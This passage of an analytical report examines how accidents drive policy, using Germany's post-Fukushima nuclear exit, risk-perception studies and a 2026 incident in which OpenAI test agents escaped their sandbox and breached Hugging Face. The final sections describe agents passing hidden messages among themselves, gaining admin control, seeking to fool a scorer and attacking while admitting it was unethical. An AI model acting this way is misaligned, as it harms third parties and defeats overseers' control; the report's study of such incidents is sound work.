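Meyer and Schoen studied how the alarm affected the governing parties. They used online surveys of around 1,000 people each, run between 2009 and 2011. One was under way when the accident happened, and they added questions on nuclear power for the last 300 respondents. People placed themselves on a scale from −5, for closing every reactor immediately, to +5, for building more.

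| Average position on nuclear power | June/July 2010 | March 2011, after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | −1.02 | −2.24 |
| CDU/CSU supporters | +1.46 | −1.34 |
| Social Democrat supporters | −1.95 | −3.06 |
| Green supporters | −3.10 | −3.88 |

The Christian Democrats' supporters moved furthest, switching sides on nuclear power. In the days after the accident they still placed their party at about +0.2, so they had moved further than they thought the party had, and were not just following its leaders.

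Meyer and Schoen estimate that 9 to 14 percent of the CDU/CSU's core supporters would have stopped voting for it if it had kept its position on nuclear power. The loss would have equaled one to two percent of all voting intentions, and the Greens would have gained the most. To reach these estimates, Meyer and Schoen measured how far each group of voters was from the position it attributed to the party and how strongly this distance affected voting, controlling for party loyalty and left-right views. They then repeated the calculation using the positions voters had attributed to the parties in mid-2010.

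The change of course won the government no new voters. In May, 72 percent of Germans did not find it credible, and only about one in eight opposition supporters did. Instead, it helped the government avoid losing voters, partly by taking nuclear power out of politics. By the 2013 federal election, nuclear power was no longer a campaign issue.

Meyer and Schoen consider their figure of one or two percent an underestimate, because their simulation leaves out the hard campaign the opposition would have run against a government that kept its reactors. The electoral threat was also immediate. The government announced the moratorium thirteen days before the election in Baden-Württemberg, a state with nuclear plants that the Christian Democrats had governed for decades. The party still lost, and the Greens went on to lead a state government for the first time. The permanent exit followed that defeat.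 This does not prove that Merkel acted for votes, and Meyer and Schoen say their data cannot show what motivated party leaders.

The simulation does point to the role of a credible opposition party, which AI policy mostly lacks. CDU/CSU supporters who turned against nuclear power could defect to a party that had opposed it from the beginning. A government that ignores public alarm over an AI accident risks much less if no rival party campaigns for restraint.

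### The movement and the law that were already there

Hockenos (2011), in *Germany's nuclear endgame*, credits the exit to a German anti-nuclear movement that had campaigned for nearly forty years. *'Nuclear Power? No, Thank You!'*, a book chapter on the German exit, reports that on 12 March, the day after the accident, protesters formed a human chain 45 kilometres long from an old nuclear plant to the state capital. A protest of that size could not have been assembled overnight unless the movement was already well organised.

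The anti-nuclear movement also had a political party, the Greens, and the support of most of the public. The Greens had sat in the federal parliament since the early 1980s and had governed with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005, during which time the original phase-out became law. In August 2010, seven months before Fukushima, 62 percent of Germans wanted a complete phase-out. Just after the accident, 71 percent did. The accident thus enlarged an existing majority, which the government had defied when it extended the reactors' lives.

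Schreurs (2012), in *The politics of phase-out*, adds that the exit built on earlier governments' promotion of renewable electricity and energy efficiency. Supporters of the exit could therefore say where the electricity would come from. In Kingdon's framework, the policy stream already contained a developed proposal, an exit law with a known design that the suppliers had once accepted. Legislators needed only to cancel the extension and add dates.

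These conditions explain the content of the 2011 law better than anything about Fukushima does. They can't explain its timing, because the movement, the majority and the old law all existed in autumn 2010, when the government instead extended the reactors' operating lives. The change came in 2011 because the accident frightened the governing parties' own voters, who until then had been content with the extension, and so removed the political support for it. Without the accident, a later government of Social Democrats and Greens might have repealed the extension anyway, but the oldest reactors would probably have run for some years longer.

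### What other countries did after the same accident

Fukushima comes close to a natural experiment in policy, because many governments learned of the same event on the same day. Switzerland decided on a gradual exit, and Italians voted down plans to build new reactors. France, the United States and India kept their nuclear policies, and Britain went on with its programme of new plants. The accident alone cannot explain these different responses.

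The countries that changed their nuclear policy after Fukushima did so in different ways. Italy had already closed its four reactors after Chernobyl, so its voters gave up only planned reactors. Switzerland ruled out new reactors but let the existing ones keep running. Germany took working reactors off the grid within days, and Goebel and colleagues regard its reaction as unique.

One explanation is that German nuclear policy was already polarised. Adrian Rinscheid's *Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change* (2015) compares national responses to Fukushima and argues that the outcome depended on the "policy subsystem", the agencies, parties, companies and campaigners that deal with a subject, and particularly on how polarised it was. A disaster can tip the balance between two opposing camps. If nearly everyone with influence agrees, however, they are likely to treat it as a technical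 problem and recommend better safety equipment. The argument fits Germany, where the anti-nuclear camp had its own party, movement and law.

The divergence between Germany and France is also older than Fukushima. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power*, a conference paper, traces it through several shocks. France responded to the oil crisis of the 1970s with a large nuclear programme under the slogan "No oil, no gas, no coal, no choice". It kept that policy intact after Chernobyl, while German opinion turned almost completely against nuclear power. The two countries diverged in much the same way after Fukushima, twenty-five years later. This is hard to explain by the particulars of either accident, which suggests that lasting national differences decide how a country reacts.

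A comparison of a handful of countries can't show which national difference matters most, because each pair differs in several ways. France, for example, got most of its electricity from nuclear power and had little to replace it with, whereas Germany depended on it much less. France also had a weaker anti-nuclear party. The comparison does rule out the idea that a sufficiently shocking accident has a predictable effect on policy.

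For AI, this implies that the same incident could lead to a licensing law in one country and nothing in another. The countries most likely to act would be those that already have an organised opposition and alternatives to the product, and these may not be the countries where frontier developers are based. Germany's exit closed the country's own reactors, whereas a strict law in a country without a frontier developer could restrict which models people there use but would not stop anyone from training one elsewhere.

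### What the fast exit cost in court

The moratorium was the quickest measure but also the legally weakest. Administrative courts later ruled that the order closing the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the authorities had not given its operator, the utility RWE, a proper hearing.

The August law held up much better in court. Nuclear subsidiaries of three of the four largest energy suppliers, together with a company that operated a nuclear plant, argued before the Federal Constitutional Court that it violated their property rights. In December 2016, the court found most of the law compatible with the constitution and left the closing dates in force. It also distinguished the kinds of loss for which a state has to pay from those for which it does not.

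The companies argued that the state had expropriated them, which would have required compensation. The court disagreed, holding that expropriation under German law requires the state or someone else to acquire the property, and nobody had acquired the reactors or the cancelled allowances. The phase-out law had only limited what the owners could do with their property. Such a limit must be proportionate, but it does not automatically entitle the owner to compensation. The court added that a permit to run a nuclear plant is not in itself protected property.

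It then considered three kinds of loss:

- **The extra allowances of 2010.** The state could cancel these without compensation, even though they were worth about twelve years of production per plant. The companies had done nothing to earn them, and the extension had been in force too briefly for anyone to have adapted to it for good.
- **The original allowances of 2002.** These deserved more protection, because they had been the companies' compensation for accepting the first phase-out. Under the fixed closing dates two of the complainants could not use up substantial parts of theirs. The legislature could have avoided this by staggering the dates differently, so this part of the law was unconstitutional.
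- **Investments made during the extension.** Companies that had spent money on their plants between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, relying on the new policy, were entitled to some kind of settlement. The legislature had itself encouraged them to invest.

The court also held that a legislature may act on an accident that reveals no new danger and changes only the public's awareness of the risk, at least for a high-risk technology whose use depends on public acceptance. This precedent would make it harder for an AI developer to challenge a German law passed after a near miss abroad, though courts in other countries needn't follow it.

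Both sides could claim some success. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company and one of the complainants, welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the law should have included compensation. RWE noted that the ruling would not affect the nuclear exit (Clean Energy Wire, 2016).

Germany closed its eight oldest reactors long before it settled what it owed the companies for the exit. The court gave the legislature until the end of June 2018 to correct the law, and parliament passed an amendment that July. But in 2020, nine years after the accident, the court ruled that this amendment had never entered into force and that the legislature was still obliged to act (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The government and the companies reached a settlement only after that ruling.

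Under the court's reasoning, a law that forbids a company to run an AI model is easier to defend than one that transfers the model to the state, because only in the second case does the state acquire property. A state that has recently used subsidies or promises to encourage companies to build data centres may also owe them compensation if it stops them from using those centres after an accident.

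### How long such decisions last

German nuclear policy was unstable before Fukushima. A new majority weakened the 2002 phase-out after eight years by extending reactor lifetimes, and that extension lasted about three months. Until the plants close, a phase-out is as easy to repeal as any other law, so the 2002 allowances gave campaigners little security.

The 2011 exit has proved more durable, partly because it passed with broad support, including from the parties that had wanted the extension. Since all the large parties now held roughly the same position, none could gain by campaigning on the issue. A change of law also won't bring back a reactor once its operator has started to dismantle it and its staff have left. When Russia cut its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine, the German government let the last reactors run for a few months past the 2022 deadline, and then they closed.

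Governments elsewhere have moved back towards nuclear power as concern about energy supply and the climate has grown. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025. That year the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new reactors, and Italy's government approved a bill to prepare a return to nuclear energy. Japan has restarted some of its reactors. In these countries the policy window closed and the original arguments for nuclear power regained influence. Belgium still had reactors running and Switzerland had only banned new ones, so neither had to reverse a completed shutdown, as a German government now would.

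A halt to AI training would be closer to the Swiss decision than to the German one. A company that stops training keeps its chips, staff and existing models, and could start again as soon as the law changes. To make a halt last, a state would have to either do something harder to undo, such as dismantling hardware, or keep a majority in favour of the halt.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

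The Fukushima accident happened abroad, which simplified German politics in some ways. Nobody had to establish which German company was at fault, and no German company had evidence to withhold. The accident discredited a technology that Germany also used, so the government could act against the whole industry at once. After an AI accident at home, the developer responsible would be a party to the dispute, and its competitors could say that their own systems were different.

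Reactors are also easy to find and count. Germany had seventeen, at known sites, and anyone could tell whether one was supplying electricity. An operator could not copy a reactor or move it to another country. The largest data centres are similar, but the models trained in them are files, which a company can run elsewhere and thieves can copy. An order closing every large data centre in a country would therefore leave the models already trained there usable.

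Germany could replace the nuclear power it gave up. Coal and gas plants covered much of the gap at first, which was worse for the climate, while renewables expanded. Households still had electricity, so few voters lost anything they would notice immediately. By contrast, people and companies that rely on a frontier AI model would notice the day it was withdrawn, unless an older or foreign model could do the same work.

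Time is probably the hardest condition to reproduce. German opponents of nuclear power had forty years to win over the public, build a party, enter government and write an exit law. The industry had negotiated the terms of its phase-out a decade before the accident. Campaigns to halt advanced AI are only a few years old, and no frontier developer has agreed to a schedule for shutting down. After an AI accident, legislators who wanted such a schedule would have to negotiate it before public alarm faded.

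## What makes an AI incident alarming

The damage an event does is a poor guide to its salience, meaning how strongly it holds the attention of the public and policymakers. The Fukushima nuclear accident harmed nobody in Germany, but it frightened so many German voters that the law was changed. Mass shootings cause a tiny share of American gun deaths, yet they lead legislators to introduce many more gun bills. Psychologists have looked for better guides to salience since the 1970s, and their findings help explain why an AI agent can break into a company's network without alarming most voters.

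### Dread and unfamiliarity

In early studies of risk perception, researchers asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed this work in *Perception of risk* (1987), which became a standard reference. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, as did a group of college students, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts considered X-rays riskier than the League members did, ranking them seventh rather than twenty-second.

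The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity kills in a year. The other groups could also estimate deaths fairly well when researchers asked them to, but they had other things in mind when they judged risk. To find out what these were, researchers had people rate hazards on many characteristics, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether science understands the danger. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that condenses correlated ratings into a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for much of the pattern:

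- **Dread.** A hazard scores high if people feel they can't control it, fear it at a gut level, and think it could kill many people at once. An unfair division of risks and benefits also raises the score. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic calls "unknown risk". A hazard scores high if it is new, if people can't observe it or tell that they are exposed, and if its harm comes late. Several chemical technologies scored high.

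Of the two dimensions, dread is more closely tied to public demand for regulation. Slovic reports that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' judgments of risk were only weakly related to either dimension. This correlation across hazards does not show that an accident that makes a technology more dreaded will also make people want stricter rules for it, though that seems likely.

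AI is hard to place on these dimensions because people meet it in different forms. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has chosen to do so, can see what it produces, and can stop using it. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers affects patients who never chose to use it, can't see it, and can't stop it. The same model might power both. Whether an incident makes AI in general more frightening may therefore depend on whether people connect the agent in the news with the chatbot on their phone, and using the chatbot every day could make that connection less likely.

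### An accident as a signal

Slovic also explains why the number of victims can matter little. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the families affected, because people already understand how trains fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. He calls this the accident's signal value and found that it depends on where the hazard falls on the two dimensions.

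This reaction can be quite rational, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose you think there is a 90 percent chance that a new technology is safe, with one serious accident every thousand years, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, with one every ten years. An accident happens in the first year. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the technology is dangerous is now

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.92.

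One accident has raised your estimate from 10 percent to 92 percent, and the calculation does not use the number of deaths. A train wreck would hardly change your estimate, because long experience has already established how often trains crash. The most informative AI incidents would be those that people had considered very unlikely, such as one that a developer had publicly ruled out. An incident that the developer had predicted in its own safety documents would teach readers of those documents less.

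The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is Slovic's main example. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from one of the reactors. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. For days officials gave conflicting accounts of whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, but far more people left.

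Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident, and Slovic writes that experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. He still judged that no other accident in American history had been so costly to society. It devastated the utility that owned the plant, increased opposition to nuclear power, and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded changes to operator training, control rooms and emergency planning.

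Utilities had already cut back sharply on new reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. The accident probably deepened the American nuclear industry's decline and made a recovery harder, though people often blame it for the whole decline. The change in regulation is easier to attribute to the accident, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor in the country, so it could impose new conditions without waiting for Congress to create a regulator.

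Three Mile Island was also a near miss. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, so the industry could truthfully say that the last line of defence had worked, while critics could just as truthfully say that confused operators had come close to a disaster. Much of the public sided with the critics, although people in experiments more often find near misses reassuring.

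### When a near miss reassures

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's decisions had ended in a successful mission, a failed one, or a near-miss in which chance averted failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission had failed.

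This experiment is the most relevant to blame after an AI incident. If people judge developers as they judged this manager, a company whose agent nearly caused a catastrophe would have much the same reputation as one whose agent behaved well.

In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley had people choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew of an earlier near miss chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so they may not have chosen it because they had concluded that the hazard was less likely to do harm. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, while people work out probabilities by applying rules. If so, publishing a better estimate of the danger after an AI near miss may do little to change how people feel about it.

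How people interpret a near miss can change how they respond to later risks. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Among people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened, this effect weakened or disappeared, and they took more precautions than the first group. The pattern held across groups with different levels of expertise.

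A near miss may not raise concern even when people realise how lucky they were. According to the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, in *Interpreting Near Misses* (2014), people who heard that only luck had prevented an accident were about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near miss at all.

| What people knew about earlier events | Precautions against the next hazard |
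|---|---|
| Nothing about a near miss | The level used for comparison |
| A near miss in which the system seemed to hold | Clearly fewer |
| A near miss in which only luck prevented harm | About the same as with no information |

Campaigners who persuade everyone that only luck kept an AI near miss from becoming a disaster may only bring concern back to its level before the incident. Their opponents can push concern below that level just by relying on the more natural interpretation.

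Expertise offers limited protection against false reassurance after a near miss. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied both professional risk experts and the general public. According to a Newswise press release, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both groups then took fewer precautions when deciding whether to buy flood insurance or leave before a hurricane. Officials who judge AI incidents might make the same mistake.

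A later experiment suggests that near misses make people less cautious partly by making them more optimistic. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about earlier near misses, then asked how they would respond to a hurricane threat. Those who knew of a near miss without bad consequences became more optimistic in general and took less protective action, though their appetite for risk did not change. A near miss with conspicuous negative details did not have this effect, so a little visible damage may keep a near miss from reassuring people.

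The effect in these experiments may be smaller among people facing a real storm than among people reading about one. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a 1998 study of how people responded to two hurricanes. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions. The experiments also mostly measured private precautions, and people can't protect themselves from AI by evacuating. A voter would bear little of the cost of a licensing law, so she might support one even if she wouldn't pay for flood insurance.

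### Why small incidents may become normal

Sandman has an explanation for why safety professionals find near misses more alarming than other people do, though he says he has found no study that tests it. Professionals believe they know roughly what share of dangerous incidents end in an accident, so to them more incidents mean more accidents. Most people don't know the share, so they treat every harmless incident as evidence that dangerous incidents rarely end in accidents.

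The expected number of accidents in a year is N × q, where N is the number of dangerous incidents and q is the share that end in an accident. Someone who knows q becomes more worried as N rises. But suppose a person has no information about q and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n incidents, all harmless, this person's best estimate of q is 1/(n + 2). That is one third after one incident and one twelfth after ten, so the eleventh incident will seem much less threatening than the second did.

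Even so, this person should not conclude that the world has become safer. If ten harmless incidents happened this year and ten more are likely next year, each with a 1/12 chance of being an accident, the expected number of accidents next year is about 0.8. With one incident a year, the expected number is only about 0.3. People who consider only the risk per incident may relax while the yearly risk grows.

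With AI, q may also change. If a model breaks into a network and does no harm there, that is evidence about that model in that setting, but a more capable successor might do more with the same access. Past harmless incidents would then be weak evidence about the next one, even though people would have grown used to reading about them.

Organisations can grow used to danger too. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes how hospital staff come to accept even serious breaches of standards, which can continue for years. Engineers at an AI company might likewise stop reporting small violations by their agents after enough of these violations have ended harmlessly. The public would then hear about fewer incidents, even though the systems were no safer. But Banja writes about behaviour inside organisations, so his article is weak evidence about how voters react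 to news.

Repeated incidents that bore the public might still add to the experience that leads officials to act. The effect would depend largely on whether later incidents seem similar to earlier ones. If each one does slightly more damage than the last, people would have less reason to think the danger is fixed and small.

### Which features would raise salience

Software intrusions lack much of what made Three Mile Island frightening. They produce few pictures, and those show logs or office buildings. The victims may be companies, whose customers never learn that anyone copied their data. There may be no place for families to evacuate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Specialists found the intrusion extraordinary, but it also lacked these features that make an incident dramatic to the public.

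The developer often has the first opportunity to explain such an event. A company that says it detected an intrusion, stopped it and informed the authorities is telling people that its safeguards worked. Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute rescues. Many AI incidents will involve both chance and rescue, because engineers may stop an agent only after it has happened to choose a harmless target. The company's account would naturally emphasize the engineers' intervention over the luck.

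Identifiable victims would probably draw more attention to an AI incident. It is easier to sympathise with a named patient whose operation was cancelled than with the people behind ten thousand leaked records. The gun studies support this only loosely, because mass shootings differ from other homicides in several ways besides how much the public learns about the victims.

There is better evidence that physical damage makes an incident alarming, because the hurricane experiments compared near misses with and without visible signs of harm. Journalists could also film the damage. But if an AI agent altered a chemical plant's controls and caused a fire, it would look like other industrial accidents, and people might blame the plant.

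An interrupted service brings an incident to the attention of people who would never read about network security. The attack on Colonial Pipeline left American drivers queuing for petrol. If an AI agent shut down card payments for a day, millions of people would notice at once and would not need a journalist to explain why it mattered to them. They might still ask only for the payments to be restored, because an interruption draws attention to infrastructure more reliably than to the developer that trained the model.

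An AI agent acting against its instructions would bear most directly on the fear of AI itself. Criminals using an AI tool to rob a bank pose a new version of a familiar danger, and people can demand that the police catch them. If an agent robs a bank that its operators had told it to leave alone, the danger comes entirely from the loss of control, and perceived lack of control is a main component of dread. Such an incident also has high signal value, since the next agent might disobey in a more dangerous setting. The evidence that disobedience would cause alarm is indirect, because it rests on how people rate other hazards.

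A developer's conduct after an incident can add to the alarm. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, wrote hypothetical news stories about an environmental risk and varied how the responsible agency treated worried citizens. In two of the experiments, readers perceived more risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy. An AI developer that withheld logs or contradicted itself might therefore frighten people more than the incident alone would. A prompt and open response could likewise calm people even if the danger remained.

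### What is known about opinion after AI incidents

There appears to be no good published experiment on how an AI incident changes support for coercive action against developers. The features listed above are based on evidence from hurricanes, spacecraft and reactors, so we can only guess that they apply to AI.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same news story, varying whether an agent followed or defied its operator's orders, whether a patient was hurt, whether a service stopped, and whether the developer attributed the outcome to skill or luck. A control group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then answer the same questions about particular measures, such as licences for frontier developers or an order to halt training. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasts, which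 matters because passing a law usually takes longer than that.

Opinion polls can capture reactions to real events, but they are harder to interpret. No published poll seems to isolate the effect of the July 2026 attack by asking comparable people the same questions shortly before and after it, as the German survey did for Fukushima. The AI incidents of 2026 also came close together, so a rise in concern between June and September could reflect any of them, or the political argument that followed.

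A single poll question about whether the government should regulate AI would also combine several grievances. People who fear that an agent will escape control may want tests and limits on what developers can train. People who live near a planned data centre may object to its noise or to higher electricity bills, and would be content if the company built it elsewhere. Workers worried about their jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation. All of them could say they favour regulation, but only the first group would have changed its mind because of an agent's behaviour.

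Separate questions would help tell these groups apart. If support for licensing rose by eight points after an attack while support for restricting data centres rose by two, the six-point difference would roughly estimate the effect specific to AI agents. This estimate would be too low if the attack also turned people against data centres, which is plausible. Goebel and colleagues did a similar check using Germans' worries about crime and jobs after Fukushima.

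Politicians, however, may not care much where the anger comes from. A data centre has a fixed location, neighbours and an electricity bill, so it provides the definable place and community that an attack by an AI agent often lacks. Opponents of a local data centre could cite the attack as another reason to refuse planning permission. Even if they won, the developer could continue training the same model in another state.

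## How an incident is traced to a developer

Before a government can fine or restrict a particular developer over an incident, it has to connect the incident to that developer. Attribution means establishing, in a way others accept, which system caused a harm and which organisation is responsible for it. A government can act on general anger about AI without attribution, for example by refusing permission for a data centre.

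Investigators of an AI incident need to establish which system acted, why it acted, and who should answer for it. Technical records such as network logs may be enough to identify the system. To explain its behaviour, investigators also need to know how the developer trained it, what instructions it had and which safeguards were on. Responsibility depends partly on law and politics, so people who agree on all the technical facts may still disagree about who is responsible.

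### Accident, negligence and intent

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a hardship becomes a matter for government when people come to attribute it to human action rather than fate. Interest groups therefore compete to have their explanation accepted. Stone called these explanations causal stories and sorted them by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result.

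| | Someone intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause, such as an assault | Inadvertent cause, such as carelessness or an unforeseen side effect |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause, such as a machine that carries out somebody's will | Accident, such as an earthquake or a machine that runs amok |

Stone put machines that run amok in the same category as earthquakes. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computers would welcome that comparison, since nobody is to blame for an earthquake. A critic would reply that the developer trained the agent and chose to run it, so the break-in was the unintended result of a purposeful act. Stone put carelessness in that category.

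How people explain an incident affects which remedy seems reasonable to them. Those who think it was an accident will want help for the victims and better defences, but will see no reason to punish anyone. Those who think the developer was careless are more likely to favour liability, inspections or licences, which give companies a reason to take more care.

Intentional harm usually leads to criminal charges. When criminals misuse a model, the developer faces somewhat less pressure because the criminals intended the harm. When an agent defies its instructions, some people will attribute the intent to the model itself. A court can't punish a model, so they may ask for limits on training or running such systems.

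Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell call the struggle over how to interpret a crisis a "framing contest". Their article *Crisis Exploitation* (2009) draws on fifteen cases. Some participants dismiss the event as an unfortunate incident that calls for no change. Others see a serious threat and defend existing policies against it, while critics see an opportunity to expose the flaws in those policies.

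Whoever holds the evidence has an advantage in a framing contest, and that advantage is larger when outsiders can find out less for themselves.

### What outsiders could learn about Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce it. Two days later, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first suspected their own reactor, but other Swedish stations were also measuring unusual radiation. The mixture of radioactive substances was typical of a reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow whether there had been an accident, and officials there denied knowing of one. That evening the Soviet news agency admitted the accident in a few sentences.

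Sweden could trace the Chernobyl fallout without Soviet records because the fallout carried physical evidence of its source. But foreign instruments could not show why the reactor had exploded. In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken safety rules, and an international advisory group largely accepted this account. In 1992, with more Soviet information available, the same group put much more weight on flaws in the reactor's design. The change mattered because a design flaw made every other reactor of that type dangerous too.

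An AI agent leaves evidence on the computers it enters, but the evidence may not identify the model. Different models can issue the same commands, and an agent can route its traffic through rented or stolen accounts. The victim of a break-in may therefore know exactly what happened to its servers but not whose system did it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

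Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the AI hosting company's production infrastructure. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to the police. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether this was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or one that anyone could download.

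Hugging Face had also tried to use commercial AI models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and placed the agents in a "sandbox", an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May in its technical report on the incident.

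| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving messages for one another in a shared internal software store |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet, and an internal team notices around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff link it to a cyber test and decide that they needn't stop the test |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken administrator control of the store, and they shut it down |
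| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a new copy of the store |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
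| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the attack to OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Matching records from OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

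Hugging Face might therefore have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually without OpenAI's help. But a server name shows only where traffic passed, and a criminal who had broken into OpenAI could have used the same server. OpenAI's records showed that its own models had issued the commands, and which models they were.

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity. Nobody at OpenAI connected its tests to the attack until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to the later technical report. Even then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face said the attackers had entered through a malicious dataset. The technical report includes all three.

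OpenAI also corrected its description of the main model. On 21 July it called the model "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype never intended for release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers such corrections healthy if they are dated, because readers can then see what the companies knew and when. That seems right, but most people will remember the first version, which the developer had a large part in writing.

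The best estimate of how many agents took part comes from two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research prototype, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. The agents that took part were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these tests.

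According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. In under thirteen hours, they went from controlling one of these processes to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents' control shut them down, and that the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

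### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test they were taking. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Both explanations describe cheating, but the longer investigation found a stranger sequence of events.

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Many of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget kept looking for other ways to pass.

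Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might have clues about it.

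OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The attack was therefore useless even for cheating, and no one would have guessed the motive by asking only what an attacker could gain from Hugging Face.

The investigators inferred the agents' motives mostly from their chain of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. This text may not reflect everything that determines a model's behaviour. In it, agents repeatedly acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, and the reasons they gave were mostly that the shared research would be useful and that they should help their fellow agents.

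This evidence can support each of Stone's main explanations. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Both remarks support the accident explanation. But OpenAI had offered Hugging Face special access to its models and was helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face had practical reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

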